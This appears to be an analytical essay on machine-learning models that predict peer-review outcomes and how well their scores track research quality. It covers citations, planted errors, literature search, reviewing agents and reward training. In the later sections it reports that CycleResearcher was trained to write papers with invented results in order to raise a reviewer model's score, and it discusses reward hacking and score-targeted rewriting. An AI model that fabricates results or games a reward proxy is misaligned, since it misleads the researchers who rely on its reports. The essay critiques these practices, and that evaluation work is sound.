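Konan and colleagues compared scores with citations for 678 test papers from ICLR 2025, the only year for which they had both full ratings and citation counts. The correlation with citations was about 0.25 for the image model's score, 0.26 for the human ratings and 0.31 for a 14-billion-parameter text model. With this many papers, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the three are hard to tell apart. The papers had also been collecting citations for less than two years, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

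The measured correlation of 0.25 is twice the 0.12 expected if ratings were the only link. Noise in the ratings is a simpler explanation for the gap than the model detecting something reviewers miss. Suppose the score and citations are both related to an opinion that reviewers broadly share, and a paper's average rating measures that opinion imperfectly. The expected correlation between score and citations is then ab divided by the reliability of the ratings, or about 0.23 with the NeurIPS figure of 0.55 as the reliability.

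Acceptance itself could also have produced some of the correlation, because papers in the conference programme get more readers. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had more citations 64% of the time and a higher PaperScorer score about 74% of the time. If acceptance were the only link between score and citations, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.10. Human ratings are much more closely tied to decisions, so acceptance could account for more of their 0.26 correlation with citations.

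Something besides acceptance, perhaps quality or topic, therefore seems to connect PaperScorer's score with citations. Xu and colleagues found that emerging topics had well above-average acceptance rates at ICLR 2025, and a paper in a growing field has more potential readers to cite it. Repeating the measurement within research areas, separately for accepted and rejected papers, would show how much of the 0.25 remains.

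### Human ratings and citations

Older conferences provide better evidence about the human ratings, because their papers have had longer to collect citations. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers submitted to it. Among the 414 accepted papers, ratings had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). The correlation was 0.22 among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, most of which had appeared at other venues. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

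*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) found a much higher correlation of 0.46 across all ICLR 2020 submissions. The correlation fell to about 0.2 among posters and among rejected papers, and to around zero within the small groups of spotlights and orals. Tran and colleagues concluded that most of the 0.46 came from the attention that accepted papers receive. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) covered more years but only accepted papers with at least one citation.

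| Papers | Correlation of ratings with citations | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 0.05 | Cortes and Lawrence |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected and traced | 0.22 | Cortes and Lawrence |
| ICLR 2020, all | 0.46 | Tran and colleagues |
| ICLR 2020, posters | 0.17 | Tran and colleagues |
| ICLR 2020, rejected or withdrawn | 0.22 | Tran and colleagues |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 0.15 | Hoepner and colleagues |
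| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 0.09 to 0.10 | Hoepner and colleagues |
| ICLR 2025, half accepted | 0.26 | Konan and colleagues |

Some of these studies correlate ranks and others use the logarithm of the citation count, so small differences between rows mean little. Correlations are consistently low among accepted papers.

### How selection weakens the correlation

Part of that pattern is arithmetic. Conferences accept papers largely on their ratings, so accepted papers have similar ratings, and differences this small cannot predict much. If selection shrinks the spread of ratings to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation of r becomes

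ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If ratings follow a bell curve and a conference accepts the top quarter, the standard deviation of ratings is 49% as large among accepted papers as among all submissions, and 73% as large among rejected papers. A correlation of 0.30 across all submissions would then fall to 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones.

The 0.22 matches the figure for papers rejected from NeurIPS 2014. The accepted papers' 0.05 is lower than the expected 0.15, but by slightly less than two standard errors, given the uncertainty in both measurements. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. They may be right, but their data are also just about compatible with reviewers being equally mediocre at both.

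Selection can also make low ratings look harmless among accepted papers, even when they are a bad sign among submissions in general. Area chairs consider more than the average rating, so a low-rated paper that they accept probably had something else in its favour, such as an unusual idea, and may do well for that reason.

The same formula suggests that Tran and colleagues attributed too much of the overall correlation to publicity. That correlation was 0.46, and selection alone would reduce it to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. They found 0.17 and 0.22, so acceptance probably does bring citations, but it need not account for most of the overall correlation. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) examined ICLR papers from 2017 to 2019 and found no effect of rejection on citations, noting that rejected papers can still be accepted elsewhere. Comparing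 accepted and rejected papers with the same middling ratings would give a cleaner estimate of acceptance's effect on citations, although the area chairs' reasons for choosing between them would still bias it.

PaperScorer's 0.25 comes from a set of half accepted and half rejected papers, so it should be compared with the 0.46 for all ICLR 2020 submissions rather than the 0.05 for accepted NeurIPS papers. For a funder choosing among published papers, the score probably predicts later citations less well than 0.25 suggests.

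### What citations leave out

Citations are a flawed measure of quality. Cortes and Lawrence note that they don't measure adoption in industry, use in public policy or contributions to education. Hoepner and colleagues add that citations are affected by an author's popularity. When they split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between citations and ratings grew stronger in some fields and disappeared in others, which suggests that a field's popularity also distorts the totals. A citation also counts the same whether the citing paper builds on a result or refutes it.

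Ratings can be fairly good measures of quality and still correlate only weakly with citations. If ratings and citations each correlated with true quality at 0.5, and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.25.

Still, citation records give some evidence that the decision label leaves out useful information. At NeurIPS 2014, reviewers also marked whether a paper might have a major impact and rated their confidence in their review. Among accepted papers, citations had a correlation of 0.16 with the impact mark and 0.25 with confidence, both higher than with the main rating. Cortes and Lawrence speculate that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use. In Hoepner and colleagues' data, confidence was the only part of the review form that did not correlate positively with the overall rating. If the same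 holds for decisions, training a model on them would do little to teach it whatever confidence reflects.

*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* also found that highly cited papers were more likely to have divided reviewers. According to Wen, papers with several favourable ratings and one very low one are often rejected. Together these findings suggest that some papers labelled as rejections later prove influential, and a model that can recognise a divisive paper from its text may learn to give it a lower score.

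### Training on citations instead

Hoepner and colleagues trained small networks to predict a paper's citations per month from text that an existing language model had converted into lists of numbers. They tested the networks on later papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. The best version's predictions from the title and abstract had a rank correlation of 0.50 with actual citations. A similar network picked the more cited of two papers 66.5% of the time. When the networks were given only a summary of the research hypothesis, these figures fell to 0.37 and 61.5%. Sections that report results also predicted citations somewhat better than sections on methods, so the networks seem to use what a paper found as well as what it is about.

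The 0.50 is twice PaperScorer's correlation with citations, but the two were measured on different papers, and citation counts collected within two years are noisier than those for a long archive. Hoepner and colleagues found citations easier to predict than review scores. Citations are also easier to collect in large numbers, but neither advantage makes them a better measure of quality. They may be easier to predict because some topics are much more popular than others, and the topic is obvious from the abstract. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* partly dealt with this by testing its citation-trained models on pairs of papers matched by topic.

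Citations, like acceptance decisions, are an imperfect proxy for quality, but the two have different flaws. Decisions can reflect a conference's preference for long papers, while citations can reflect a field's sudden popularity. A paper that scores highly on both a model trained on decisions and a model trained on citations is therefore slightly more likely to be good than one that scores highly on only one of them.

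### Planted errors

Researchers can test whether a model's predictions depend on a paper's correctness by planting a flaw in a sound paper. This test doesn't rely on citations or reviewers' opinions, because the flaw makes the paper worse regardless of how reviewers rated the original.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran this test on 133 accepted papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They used GPT-4o-mini to map how each paper's results supported its conclusions and findings, and then break one of those links. The edits turned a correlation into a causal claim, removed a stated condition, added a conclusion that the experiments did not support, or weakened a result so that it no longer supported the text. This produced 391 flawed versions. For comparison, they made 540 versions with harmless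 changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

Dycke and Gurevych then compared the reviews of each altered version with the reviews of the original. When a paper's reasoning is broken, a competent reviewer should comment more on soundness, write more negatively and lower the score. None of the twelve systems reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any of these measures. Two of the systems, DeepReviewer and Reviewer2, had been fine-tuned on real peer reviews. As a check, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and the test easily detected its reaction. On their combined measure, Reviewer2's reaction was about 7% as large as the artificial reviewer's, and DeepReviewer's was about 2% as large.

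This counts heavily against the idea that imitating reviews teaches a model to check arguments, though two weaknesses in the test leave some room for doubt. First, human annotators judged that 90% of the edits damaged the papers' soundness, but they often disagreed about individual cases, so some flaws may have been debatable. Second, no human reviewers took the test. If they would have missed most of the same flaws, the fine-tuned models may have imitated them faithfully, and the doubtful assumption would be that decisions track quality.

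Newer general-purpose systems do better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted mathematical and experimental errors, false claims and faulty reasoning in papers from eight subject areas. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of them with a single prompt. It caught 71.6% when run through OpenAIReview, an open-source program that checks a paper passage by passage against a running summary of its definitions and claims. Pooling the comments of six models raised the figure to 83.3%. Newer models have come out since, so higher rates are probably possible now.

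Several things could explain the difference from Dycke and Gurevych's result. Nguyen and colleagues used stronger models, and they counted a success whenever a comment identified the planted error, even if the overall verdict would have stayed the same. A system that makes many comments is also more likely to find the error, and users of OpenAIReview complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points. Still, none of these systems had been trained on conference decisions, so any ability they have to find errors comes from general training and from a program that makes them read closely.

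The difficulty of the planted errors matters a great deal. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Current models found nearly all of the first set, so its makers switched to deleting important information to test whether reviewers notice that it is missing. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its errors by severity. In mathematics, for instance, they range from a wrong sign on a minor term to an equation whose units cannot match. It also includes unaltered copies of every paper to measure how often a reviewer objects to things that are fine.

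That graded design would suit an acceptance predictor, which outputs a single number. The score should fall when an error appears and fall further for a worse one. Konan and colleagues do not report such a test for PaperScorer. PaperScorer's score would probably barely change, because a wrong sign changes one symbol in a text of thousands of words, and even rewritten paragraphs made little difference in Yang and Wang's experiment.

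A model that fails that test may still produce scores that are related to quality. Authors who make serious mistakes may also write vaguer abstracts or run fewer experiments, and a model could detect these signs without finding any mistake. Its scores would then be informative across an ordinary set of submissions, but useless for checking a particular paper. They would also become less informative once authors started writing to raise their scores.

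### Retractions, replications, awards and second opinions

Real errors make a more natural test than planted ones. Dycke and Gurevych describe two 2025 projects, one by Zhang and Abernethy and one by Son and colleagues, that gave automatic reviewers retracted papers whose authors had reported what was wrong. GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors in Zhang and Abernethy's test. Dycke and Gurevych suspect that many of those errors could be found by recalling knowledge, such as the correct form of a standard formula, with little reasoning. Retractions also often involve problems like plagiarised figures, which nobody could detect from the paper alone. An acceptance predictor could be tested by comparing its scores for retracted papers with its scores for other papers from the same venue and year. Reviewers accepted both groups, so a lower average score for the retracted papers would mean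 that the model had detected something they missed.

Replication is a more direct test of whether a paper's claims are true. Researchers could take papers whose main experiment another team has repeated and check whether the model gives higher scores to those that held up. Reliably detecting an AUC of 0.60 would take about 130 papers that held up and 130 that did not, which is expensive if every replication means retraining a large model. Using existing replications would cost less, but researchers tend to repeat prominent work, so the sample would contain few ordinary papers.

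Awards are easier to collect. Nguyen and colleagues compared highlighted papers (award winners, orals and spotlights) with random rejected ones from ICLR and NeurIPS 2021 and 2022. They counted the problems each review system raised, assuming that weaker papers attract more comments. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 raised more problems in the rejected paper in 66% of pairs, but with so few papers the 95% interval runs from 40% to 89%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. It did better at separating highly cited papers from rejects that never found a venue (87%) and the highest-rated papers from the lowest-rated (94%). Those extremes are easy to tell apart, and GPT-5.5 may have been trained on the famous papers.

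Highlights are also chosen by the same committee that accepted the paper, so they are hardly independent of the decision. Awards given ten years later are more independent, but a conference gives only a few, all to papers it accepted, so they cannot test the boundary between acceptance and rejection. The winners are also so well known that recent language models will probably recognise them.

Experts could re-review ordinary papers. The second committees at NeurIPS did a form of this, but they presumably shared the first committees' preferences. For a more independent check, researchers could pay specialists to spend several days on each paper without knowing the decision. The specialists would mark correctness, originality and usefulness separately, because a single overall mark would hide differences between them. If PaperScorer's score then correlated with originality but not with correctness,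 users would know that it was a better guide to originality.

### The reply from the lack of a better standard

Defenders of these models can answer that every test above has its own defect, and that critics are asking for a comparison with paper quality, which nobody can measure. Researchers who study the problem largely agree that it can't be measured. Nguyen and colleagues write that paper quality has no gold-standard label, Cortes and Lawrence write that they have no ground truth for which papers were the right ones, and Hoepner and colleagues write that neither ratings nor citations are definitive. On this view, expert judgment is the best standard available, and a model can't be expected to do more than reproduce it.

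The reply is partly right, because part of what makes a conference paper good is that its community finds it interesting, and the reviewers are a sample of that community. A systematic preference among reviewers is therefore information about that part of quality rather than error. In the only direct comparison with an outside measure, PaperScorer predicted citations about as well as the human ratings did, which also favours the model. The two seem to complement each other. They correlate with citations at 0.25 and 0.26, and with each other at 0.48, so a weighted combination would correlate with citations at about 0.30.

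But equal success on one measure does not make the model a substitute for reviewers. With a correlation of 0.48, the model and the reviewers still disagree on many papers, and we cannot tell from the citation figures which is right about those. Agreement on acceptance also does not extend to finer judgments. For example, the general-purpose models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested could not tell orals from posters. Expert reviewers also read proofs, ask authors questions and change their minds, and a model trained on the final decision does none of this.

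No measure of research quality is perfect, but some are better than others. Citations, replications and specialist re-reviews are each unreliable for different reasons. If a model's score predicted all three within a single research area, quality would be a better explanation than several unrelated biases. So far PaperScorer has one such result, from one year and without a control for area.

For correctness, a better standard than the conference decision already exists. Researchers may never agree on how original a paper is, but they can agree that a proof is wrong when they have reversed an inequality in it themselves. The review-trained models given a version of this test did not respond to the flaws.

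## Using a trained reviewer for feedback, filtering and reward

A score that tracks research quality only loosely can still be useful, but it becomes less trustworthy the more strongly people select for it. An author who reads one generated review barely selects for the score. Ranking search results by score selects more strongly, and rewarding a writing model for high scores during training selects most strongly.

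Suppose someone produces n papers and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, that paper's score is on average eₙ standard deviations above the mean, with e₃ = 0.85, e₁₀ = 1.54 and e₁₀₀ = 2.51. If the correlation between score and quality is c, the paper's quality is on average c × eₙ standard deviations above the mean. PaperScorer's scores had a correlation of 0.25 with citations. If their correlation with quality is similar, the best-scoring of 100 papers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 0.6 in quality. Selection still helps, but by a quarter of what the score suggests. The correlation can also fall once writers start changing their papers to raise the score.

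### Feedback to authors

Idahl and Ahmadi built OpenReviewer for authors who have nobody to criticise a draft before they submit it. An author uploads a PDF to a web demo, corrects any errors in the extracted text, edits the review form if necessary, and gets a review. OpenReviewer can also run on an author's own hardware, which keeps unpublished work private.

Idahl and Ahmadi write that OpenReviewer is not meant to replace human peer review and that authors should combine it with other feedback. They caution that it may work less well outside machine learning, that authors may try to game such systems, and that conferences may want to use them in place of human reviewers.

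OpenReviewer presents a realistic rating as a benefit, because an overly generous one leads to disappointment later. The comments are probably more useful than the rating, though, because OpenReviewer's ratings were about as far from the human average as a constant rating would be. An author can check a comment against the paper, and a wrong one wastes only a little time. How often the comments are right is unclear, because the evaluation used GPT-4o and no human judges.

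Using a prediction to decide whether to submit is riskier. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, 82% of PaperScorer's Reject predictions are correct. If 100 authors each decided not to submit a paper because of a Reject prediction, about 18 of those papers would have been accepted.

### Ranking search results

Konan and colleagues tried adding PaperScorer's score to literature search. They used LitSearch, a benchmark that pairs written queries with the cited papers a search should find. They chose 148 hard queries, for which a standard keyword search put none of the right papers in its top five. Two search methods, the keyword search and one based on a language model, each proposed 200 candidates per query. The researchers then ranked the candidates by

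0.3 × relevance + 0.7 × p_accept

where relevance is the search method's own score, standardised within the 200 candidates. Raising p_accept from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore moves a paper as far as 1.4 standard deviations of relevance.

With the language-model search, this raised recall in the top ten results by 8.7%. If that means percentage points, the new ranking put 13 more of the 150 right papers in the top ten. The improvement applies only to hard queries. Where the search already works, the formula could rank a less relevant paper with a higher acceptance score above the right one.

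PaperScorer may also have trained on many of the right papers for the hard queries. These papers seem to come from its arXiv collection, 85% of which is training data, and Konan and colleagues do not report removing the overlap. A test on papers outside the collection would show whether this affects the results.

The benchmark also doesn't test forecasts where they are most useful, on new preprints that have no venue or citation count yet. Its correct answers are papers that researchers have already cited, so a search engine could usually look up this information instead of predicting acceptance. A fair comparison would rank the same candidates by citation count and publication status, then check whether adding PaperScorer improves the ranking.

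### Advising a reviewing agent

Konan and colleagues also gave PaperScorer's predictions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. The agent reviewed 500 ICLR papers, once with the predictions and once without. ICLR had accepted 30% of them. The researchers instructed the agent to rely on confident predictions and otherwise use its own judgment.

| Method | Correct decisions out of 500 | Accuracy |
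|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 315 | 63.0% |
| PaperScorer alone | 348 | 69.6% |
| Rejecting every paper | 350 | 70.0% |
| Claude Code with PaperScorer's prediction | 353 | 70.6% |

The prediction improved the agent's accuracy by 7.6 points, but the agent still judged only five more papers correctly than PaperScorer did, and only three more than rejecting every paper would have. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

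Nearly all of the improvement could have come from rejecting more papers. With the prediction, the agent changed 68 decisions from accept to reject, and 53 of those changes were right. It also changed 40 from reject to accept, and 20 of those were right, for no net gain. Without the prediction, more than half of the agent's accept decisions were wrong, so rejecting every paper it had accepted would have added 35 correct decisions, almost as many as the 38 that PaperScorer added. The prediction probably did carry some information, since 78% of the changes to reject were right, but accuracy at this acceptance rate is a poor measure of it.

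The 63% may also understate what the agent can do alone. In the main PaperScorer test, the same agent correctly identified 38% of accepted papers and 85% of rejected ones, which would give about 71% accuracy if 30% of papers were accepted. That test used a different prompt, and the researchers may have adjusted the cutoff. Neither prompt in the 500-paper experiment mentioned ICLR's acceptance rate. Giving the agent only that rate would show how much of the improvement requires PaperScorer.

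Konan and colleagues wanted better reviews as well as better decisions. They suggest that human reviewers may form a quick impression and then find reasons for it, so an agent that starts from a good forecast might write more realistic criticism. GPT-5.5 compared the agent's reviews with the human ones on a five-point scale. The average score rose from 4.28 to 4.33. The largest improvement, from 4.08 to 4.23, was in naming the weakness that human reviewers considered most important.

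If the agent has the verdict before it writes its reasons, those reasons are not independent evidence for the verdict. After a reject verdict, it may list more weaknesses whether or not the paper has them, and Konan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations written after a decision can be invented.

Weng and colleagues propose that if CycleReviewer's score differs sharply from an area chair's recommendation, a senior area chair could ask for another look without giving the source of the concern. Hiding the source might stop the area chair from deferring to the model, but it also prevents the area chair from judging how seriously to take the concern. The threshold for a sharp difference would have to be strict, because the predictions of a model as accurate as PaperScorer differ from about a third of decisions, or roughly 4,700 papers at ICLR 2026. The proposal also conflicts with the paper's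 own terms, which prohibit using CycleReviewer in real peer review.

### Training a writer on a reviewer's scores

Weng and colleagues built CycleReviewer mainly as a source of reward for CycleResearcher, a model that writes machine-learning papers. They first fine-tuned CycleResearcher on 12,696 accepted papers. Its input was the abstracts of the works each paper cites, and the desired output was an outline and the paper itself. They then trained it on CycleReviewer's scores:

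1. They collected the reference lists of 4,152 recent arXiv papers to use as starting points.
2. From a reference list, CycleResearcher wrote three different papers.
3. CycleReviewer simulated a panel of reviewers for each paper, and the average rating became the paper's reward.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring papers formed a pair, and the middle one dropped out.
5. Training made the better-scoring paper more probable relative to the other.
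6. The updated model wrote new papers for the next round, with a third of the data used in each round.

The fifth step uses Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), whose loss for one pair is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

Here x is the reference list, y_w the higher-scoring paper and y_l the lower-scoring one. π is the probability that CycleResearcher assigns to a text and |y| is the text's length, so the loss compares the two papers' average log-probability per token. β scales these averages, and γ is the margin by which the higher-scoring paper's scaled average should exceed the other's. Weng and colleagues added a second term that rewards the model for reproducing the higher-scoring paper. Without this term, the model produced repetitive text and its average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

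CycleResearcher ran no experiments. To speed up training, Weng and colleagues required it to make up its results, which they call "entirely fictional" on their project page. CycleReviewer could therefore reward a sensible design or a clear argument, but it could reward results only for looking convincing, not for being true. Weng and colleagues intend people or other programs to run the experiments that CycleResearcher designs, but the training also gave the model practice in writing persuasive results for experiments that nobody had run.

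CycleReviewer gave papers by the 12-billion-parameter version an average score of 5.36, slightly above the 5.24 it gave 955 human-written preprints, even though the model's papers contained invented results. Preference training accounted for only 0.24 points of the model's score.

### Choosing the best of 100 papers

Selecting papers by score affected scores much more than training did. When Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher write 100 papers and kept the highest-scoring one, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02. Even the harshest simulated reviewer gave the selected papers about 6.

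Three language-processing researchers then rated papers chosen this way and papers by the AI Scientist under ICLR's 2024 guidelines. Each rated ten papers from each system, without seeing author information.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, one attempt | 5.36 | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| All ICLR 2024 submissions | – | 5.54 |
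| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.44 (ICLR 2024) |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, while the experts rated them 1.6 points below the ICLR average for accepted papers. General leniency in CycleReviewer can't explain this gap, because it was the stricter of the two on accepted papers. Its scores for papers it selected, written by a model it helped to train, are therefore not comparable to its scores for papers by people.

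The experts did not rate any CycleResearcher papers chosen at random, so the cause of the gap is unknown. CycleReviewer may overrate everything CycleResearcher writes, or selection may have picked out the papers it overrates most. The ratings also don't show whether the paper selected from each batch of 100 was better than a typical one. Having the experts also rate one random paper from each batch would have settled both questions.

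Ten papers per expert is also a small sample. If ratings vary as much as Cortes and Lawrence estimated at NeurIPS, the average of 4.8 has a margin of error of 0.8 to 1.0 points, depending on whether the experts rated different papers or the same ones. Chance therefore cannot explain the 2.2-point gap between CycleReviewer and the experts. It could explain the 0.7-point gap between these papers and ordinary ICLR submissions, so experts may consider the papers about as good as the average submission. Weng and colleagues matched papers to each expert's interests, so the result may not hold for other topics.

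The experts also rated CycleResearcher higher than the AI Scientist for soundness, 2.6 against 2.2 out of 4, although the AI Scientist runs its experiments and CycleResearcher invents its results. Human readers who have only the text cannot easily tell real results from invented ones either.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking, in which the writer learns to get higher scores from the reviewer without improving the research. They attribute this risk to updating the writer while the reviewer stays the same, so the writer can exploit any weakness in the reviewer round after round.

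### Raising the score by rewriting

Authors can also edit a paper to try to raise its score. Konan and colleagues tested section editing on 30 accepted ICLR 2026 papers that had low presentation marks and PaperScorer scores between 45% and 50%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex rewrote one section at a time, in four rounds per section, without changing any numerical results.

The score changed by an average of about 4 to 6 points out of 100 per section, mostly in the first round. If these changes added up, rewriting all five sections would raise a borderline paper's score to about 70%, but that is probably too optimistic because each figure is partly due to luck.

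Konan and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of whether Codex received PaperScorer's score. In one it received the score after every round, and in the other it never did. This result is more reassuring if Codex received the score, because then even edits meant to raise it had little effect. Otherwise the experiment only measured ordinary editing, and an author who tried hundreds of versions against the score might raise it much more.

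The effect also depended on the kind of edit. Reorganising the narrative worked best in the discussion section (+24%), while adding evidence from tables and figures to the same section worked worst (−29%). In the methodology, only more formal notation and definitions helped. Konan and colleagues take this as a sign that PaperScorer has learned how good papers are organised. But with 600 edits across five sections and five types, each combination has only about 24, so most of the differences are uncertain. An author who followed the score would also take evidence out of the discussion, which may not help readers decide whether to believe it.

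### How use changes later training data

Once authors and reviewers use a model, it affects the decisions that later models are trained on. For example, authors may pad their papers because PaperScorer gives longer papers higher scores. Retraining can correct this if the padding doesn't impress reviewers, because length then stops predicting acceptance and the next model gives it less weight. If the padding does impress them, the next model also scores longer papers higher, and papers keep getting longer.

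The loop is harder to detect when reviewers rely on the model as well. If they adopted its verdict on a quarter of papers and decided the rest as before, a new model that repeated the old model's verdicts would be right on that quarter and on 68% of the others, or 76% overall. Its measured accuracy would be 8 points higher than the old model's, although it had learned nothing new about research.

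Authors who withhold papers with low scores create another gap in the data. Those papers never get a decision, so a later model can't learn that some of the low scores were wrong. This would harm unusual work most if the first model underrated it.

Some of the reviews and papers on OpenReview already contain generated text. The Decoder's *frustrated authors withdraw papers* describes ICLR 2026 reviewers who let language models write their reports, and authors who cited invented sources. In one submission about mapping brain activity, reviewers found references with made-up titles and co-authors called "Jane Doe". PaperScorer could not have found these fake references, because its makers delete the reference list from every paper. If reviewers miss them and accept the paper, the next model trains on it as an example of good work.

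Along with their models, Weng and colleagues released a detector that distinguishes CycleResearcher's papers from human-written ones with about 98% accuracy. The detector would help keep unedited CycleResearcher papers out of a training set. It is less likely to catch a paper that an author has rewritten, and it does not detect human-written papers that authors have tuned to score well.

### Conditions for using the score

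An acceptance predictor in use needs retraining after each conference round, and a single machine is enough to retrain a model of PaperScorer's size. Before retraining, users should test the old model on the new decisions and look for an explanation if accuracy rises or falls sharply. A rise may mean that reviewers have started using the model. Some rounds should also get less weight, such as ICLR 2026, where ICLR learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers during the review process.

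A reviewer model used as a reward needs updating much more often, because the writer model changes with every round. Weng and colleagues plan to update the two together. That will only help if people rate some of the new papers, since nothing else would show where the reviewer went wrong.

Users should also withhold the score when the model's confidence is low. Papers with middling ratings are the hardest to predict, but nobody has those ratings before review, so users have to rely on the model's confidence as a rough guide. One workable rule is to give no forecast when the score, calibrated for a balanced set, is between 0.3 and 0.7. About two thirds of ICLR papers would then get no forecast.

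The limits should apply to scores before they are corrected for the acceptance rate. After the correction, almost every Reject prediction would count as at least 70% confident, because ICLR rejects most papers. Authors should still see the corrected figure, since an uncorrected score of 0.7 means only about an even chance of acceptance at ICLR.

Withholding a reviewer model's prediction takes a different form in each use. A search engine can leave its relevance ranking unchanged, a reviewing agent can work without the prediction, and a training loop can skip pairs of papers whose scores are close.

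Every use also needs new judgments from people who haven't seen the score. For author feedback, authors can mark which comments were correct and led to a change. For search, users can judge whether the papers that moved up answered their query. For selection and reward, experts should rate the chosen papers mixed with randomly drawn ones. If ratings vary as much as they do at NeurIPS, reliably detecting a one-point difference between the two groups takes about 45 papers per group, with one rating each, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 175. If a paper reports experiments, someone should rerun them before the experts rate it.
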